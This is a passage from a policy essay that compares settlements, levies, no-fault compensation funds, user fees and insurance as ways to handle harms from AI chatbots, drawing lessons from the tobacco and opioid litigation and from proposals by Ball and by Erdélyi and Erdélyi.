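The settlements might also save lives even if deaths don't fall. Levin-Scherz writes that the federal government no longer lets communities buy naloxone or test strips with federal money, and that it has eliminated $1.7 billion in block grants and $350 million for preventing addiction and overdoses. These cuts equal about two thirds of an average year's settlement payments. If counties use their settlement money to replace this funding, the death rate may stay flat when it would otherwise have risen.

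Simply comparing counties by how much settlement money they received would give the wrong answer. The formulas for dividing the money give more to places with more overdose deaths, so the counties with the most money would appear to have the worst results. A better study would match counties with similar past death rates and compare those that started spending early with those that started late. Michigan would suit this kind of study because its local governments have spent at very different speeds, but researchers would need a dated list of purchases.

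### What the lawsuits changed

Engstrom and Rabin call the MSA "a mixed bag". They consider the money a disappointment because the states spent most of it on things other than tobacco control. They consider the public archive of company documents a great success. They recommend that future settlements restrict how governments spend the money and require companies to open their files.

They also argue that litigation can bring about regulation. A lawsuit draws attention to a problem and forces companies to release documents, and public anger then makes it easier for politicians to act against a powerful industry. Philip Morris was the second most admired company in America in a 1990 survey, but by 1999 it had the worst reputation in the country in another survey. When the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first tried to regulate cigarettes in 1996, it relied on internal company documents,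 many of which had come out in court.

Sometimes a lawsuit changes conduct before anyone settles. Tug Valley Pharmacy in West Virginia had been filling more than 150 prescriptions a day from a single pain clinic. An executive at McKesson, its distributor, learned this by reading the plaintiffs' brief in a suit against the pharmacy. McKesson stopped supplying Tug Valley with controlled drugs, and the pharmacy soon closed.

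Engstrom and Rabin call their conclusions tentative, and some of their evidence is weak. They report that 10 percent of Americans held drug companies mainly responsible for painkiller abuse in 2016, while 63 percent gave them a great deal of the blame in 2019. The 2019 question let people blame several groups, so part of that rise comes from the wording. The tobacco suits also coincided with tax rises and new research on second-hand smoke.

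Litigation can also backfire. After cities sued gun makers, Congress passed a law in 2005 that shields the industry from most such suits. AI companies might seek similar protection if the suits against OpenAI go badly for the company.

Still, the catalyst theory explains more about tobacco than the settlement's own terms do. The price rise had a modest effect and the states diverted the money, but the industry never recovered its political standing. Bloomberg Law's *Why Social Media Litigation Will Change the Game* (2026) similarly calls the main effect of the tobacco suits cultural. This benefit is the hardest to measure, so a state should not rely on it to justify a weak settlement.

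### What to measure before the money arrives

Economists can debate the MSA's effects because the government had been counting smokers for decades before it. But even good counts have gaps. For example, Engstrom and Rabin cite an estimate that official figures miss 20 to 35 percent of opioid deaths, partly because death certificates do not always mention the drug.

Official reporting can also lapse. CIDRAP reported that federal agencies had interrupted routine publication of adult smoking rates. Academics calculated the 2024 rate, 9.9 percent, from surveys the government was still conducting, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *U.S. smoking rate hits an all-time low*. The government did publish a figure for 2025. For overdoses, the CDC (2026) opened a central data channel in August.

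AI has no equivalent of these systems. A death certificate has no place to record that a chatbot encouraged a suicide, and the company holds the conversations that might show it did. The product also keeps changing. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who may lock in measures that do not work if they act early and leave people exposed if they wait for proof.

The baseline should cover at least the year before a state files the first complaint and end on the day of filing, because companies often change a product once lawyers are involved. OpenAI introduced its new version for teenagers after Florida sued but before eight other states did. A baseline that began in October would miss any improvement the new version had already made.

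For the example company, the states could start from these figures:

| Harm | Baseline | Source | Comparison | Evidence of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mental-health crises** | 110 a year per 100,000 users; 100 per 100,000 similar non-users | Hospitals and crisis lines that ask every patient about chatbot use | Non-users of the same age and medical history | The gap of 10 shrinks to 5 |
| **Fraud** | 660,000 victims a year, 30 percent of them through the company's chatbot | A yearly household survey, bank records and undercover tests | Scams that involve rival chatbots or none | Total losses fall, as well as the company's share |

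Comparing users with non-users matters a great deal when measuring crises. Suppose a recession raises the rate among non-users from 100 to 105 per 100,000, while a new safeguard halves the number of crises the chatbot causes. The rate among users stays at 110. A state that counted only users would conclude that the safeguard had no effect, although it had prevented 5,000 crises a year. Giving major safeguards to a random half of users first would provide a second check.

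A survey of 100,000 Americans would find about 190 fraud victims a year, with a margin of error of around 14 percent. It would detect a one-third drop in victims but probably not a one-tenth drop. Victims rarely know which chatbot a scammer used, so testers should also pose as scammers every month and send the same requests to the company's chatbot and its rivals.

If the company's chatbot starts refusing most of these requests and total losses stay the same, the scammers have probably moved elsewhere. Something similar happened after Purdue made OxyContin harder to crush in 2010. The economists Abby Alpert, David Powell and Rosalie Pacula found that heroin deaths rose fastest in the states where people had misused OxyContin most, and attributed as much as 80 percent of the growth to the reformulation.

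Once the states have an independent measure, they can tie money to it, as the failed national tobacco plan would have done with teenage smoking. Surveys of students would have determined whether the companies owed penalties. The penalties would have been small, at up to 8 cents a pack on top of a charge of about 62 cents, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Proposed Tobacco Settlement*.

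### No-fault funds, fees and insurance

**A no-fault fund** pays people without requiring them to show that anyone did wrong. Congress created one for vaccine injuries in 1986, after lawsuits over the whooping cough vaccine drove most of its makers out of the market. A tax on each dose, 75 cents for each disease it prevents, pays for the fund. A table lists injuries and time limits, such as a severe allergic reaction within four hours. If an injury matches the table, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it. Other claimants have to prove that the vaccine caused their injury.

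By 2025 the vaccine programme had paid more than $5 billion on about 12,000 of some 28,000 claims. Many claims take years, and the $250,000 cap on pain and suffering has never risen with inflation. Injured people must apply to the fund before they can sue a manufacturer, and in 2011 the Supreme Court ruled that they cannot sue over a vaccine's design at all.

A time limit works for vaccines because people receive them on a few known dates. Many people use a chatbot every day, so a time limit would exclude almost none of the crises that would have happened without the chatbot. An AI table would instead have to list kinds of messages, such as those that encouraged suicide or confirmed a delusion in the month before the crisis. Someone would have to determine which kinds cause harm, as epidemiologists did for vaccines.

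**A user fee** charges companies for the cost of regulating them. Under a 2009 law, tobacco companies pay the whole cost of the FDA's tobacco work, including research and a national advertising campaign for teenagers. The total has been $712 million a year since 2019, divided among the companies mainly by market share. The FDA can spend the fee only on tobacco regulation. The states together budget about the same amount for tobacco prevention, though they collect 30 times as much from settlement payments and tobacco taxes.

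The law listed the kinds of products that owe the fee and left out e-cigarettes. By 2025, e-cigarette makers still paid no fee, although the FDA was spending a large part of its effort on their products. A fee on AI should therefore be based on revenue from AI services in general, since a list of product types would soon be out of date.

**Insurance** would make insurers, rather than the state, estimate the risk. Since 1957 American nuclear operators have had to buy private cover, and after a serious accident every operator must contribute to a shared pool, which now exceeds $15 billion. But liability insurance pays only when the company is legally liable, so it would not compensate fraud victims who have no legal claim against the company. Insurers may also refuse to cover AI. In late 2025 several large insurers asked American regulators to let them exclude it from ordinary company policies.

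**A levy** is a tax with a stated purpose. Viscusi and Hersch object that the MSA works like a levy, although a small group of attorneys general agreed to it with the companies in secret and no legislature voted on it. The payments also have little to do with wrongdoing. A company that began selling cigarettes in 2005 pays the same per pack as one that lied about cancer in the 1950s, and the maker of a completely safe cigarette would pay that amount too.

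That is a serious criticism of a settlement, which is supposed to hold a company responsible for past conduct, but it hardly applies to a levy that Congress passes openly. The example company causes $1.2 billion of harm a year with 60 percent of the market. If its rivals' products cause as much harm relative to their market share, the whole industry causes $2 billion a year on revenue of about $67 billion. A levy of 3 percent would cover that harm, while a settlement with the example company alone would leave out the $800 million its rivals cause.

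### Does liability suit frontier AI?

Dean Ball (2025) argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that lawsuits may be a poor way to govern the most capable AI systems, usually called frontier AI. Ball, a policy researcher who later worked on AI at the White House, points out that developers change their models almost weekly and that the cost of a given capability falls roughly tenfold in a year. He adds that nobody fully understands how to control these systems and that the problem may never be solved perfectly. If he is right, a developer would learn little about how to make its next model safer from a verdict that arrives four years after an injury.

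Ball proposes that the government authorise several private bodies to inspect AI developers. A developer could choose to join one and meet a higher standard of care than the law requires. In return, nobody could sue it in tort over customers' misuse of its models. The inspectors would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally, and would compete on cost and method. Ball prefers this to a single federal regulator, which he thinks would adapt too slowly.

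The protection would not cover consumer protection or civil rights laws, so much of the states' case against OpenAI could continue. Its effect on victims depends on the meaning of "misuse". Scammers who use the example company's chatbot are plainly misusing it, so their victims would lose a claim, though one they could seldom bring anyway. It is less clear whether a teenager in distress is misusing a chatbot. In 2025 OpenAI argued that a 16-year-old's suicide resulted partly from his misuse of ChatGPT. If a court accepted that reading, Ball's protection would remove families' strongest suits.

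Competition among inspectors could also weaken the standard, because a developer can choose the body it expects to be lenient. Credit-rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities. Ball's plan includes safeguards against this, but they would depend on the government noticing the problem.

The argument for liability is that regulators don't need to know the right precaution in advance. The company knows its product best, and if it has to pay for the damage, it has a reason to find the precaution itself. Weil's proposed punitive damages for near misses would also give it a reason to prevent disasters that have not happened. Lawsuits also apply to developers who would never volunteer for inspection, and they expose documents that an inspector might keep confidential.

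Much of the disagreement is about whether juries can judge reasonable care in a field that changes every few months. Juries already do this in medicine, with the help of expert witnesses and professional standards, but AI has few settled standards. One compromise would be to let a certificate count as evidence of reasonable care while still allowing the suit. Developers would have a reason to get certified, families could still obtain the company's records, and a plaintiff could try to show that the inspector missed something.

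### A compensation fund for AI

Erdélyi and Erdélyi (2020), in *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around*, share Ball's worry that unpredictable liability discourages useful work, but they also want victims compensated. They argue that courts generally hold people responsible only for harm they could have foreseen, and some AI systems behave in ways nobody could foresee. Making companies liable for all harm would close that gap, but Erdélyi and Erdélyi think it would punish innovation too harshly.

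They propose "AI guarantee schemes", modelled on the schemes that protect customers when a bank fails. A scheme would pay quickly when a lawsuit was hopeless, too expensive or too complicated, and the AI industry would provide some or all of the money. Ordinary liability would remain for everyone else. The European Parliament suggested something similar in 2017, when it asked for compulsory insurance for robots, backed by a fund.

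The example company's fraud victims fit this proposal well because their losses are real and their lawsuits have no hope of succeeding. But they would have to prove both the loss and the use of AI, whereas a failed bank's records show exactly what each customer had. The scheme could accept bank records as proof of the loss and pay 30 percent of it, the same formula that would suit a settlement with the example company. If every chatbot maker contributed, the scheme could pay 50 percent, because scammers use some chatbot in half of these frauds.

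A guarantee can also make companies careless, since the fund pays for their mistakes. American deposit insurance deals with this by charging riskier banks more, and an AI scheme could set contributions by each company's results in the undercover tests. The scheme should also be able to recover money from a company that was at fault. Otherwise a developer that ignored warnings would pay no more than its careful rivals.

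### Settlement against levy

| | Settlement | Levy | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Speed** | Nearly three years from the states' suits to a deal for Meta; four and a half for tobacco | Quick once Congress agrees, but the FDA first claimed power over cigarettes in 1996 and got it in 2009 | Settlement |
| **Coverage** | Only the companies that sign | Every company with American revenue, including new ones, but not free models that people run themselves | Levy |
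| **Certainty of funding** | A court can enforce it, but the company may shrink or fail | Does not depend on one company, but Congress can let it lapse | Neither |
| **Democratic control** | Officials and the company negotiate in private | Legislators vote in public and can change it later | Levy |

A settlement can provide steadier funding than a tax. Congress taxed oil and chemical companies to clean up toxic waste sites under the Superfund programme, but the taxes expired at the end of 1995. The fund had almost run out by 2003, and Congress did not restore the taxes until 2021 and 2022. The MSA's payments have shrunk, but they have arrived every year since the states began collecting them.

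Democratic control does not guarantee better spending either. Elected legislators diverted the tobacco money, and a levy without a binding purpose would let them do the same. The advantage of a levy is that voters can see who set it, and a later legislature can lower it if the harm turns out to be smaller than expected.

Speed may matter most for AI. A company that doubles its users every year will have eight times as many after three years, so waiting for a levy leaves much of the harm uncompensated. The states could settle first and still leave room for a law. Under the MSA, if Congress passed a tobacco law by November 2002 that made the companies pay and gave the money to the states, the companies could deduct those payments from what they owed under the settlement. With a similar clause, the example company would not have to pay twice, and would have less reason to lobby against a levy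 that also charged its rivals.
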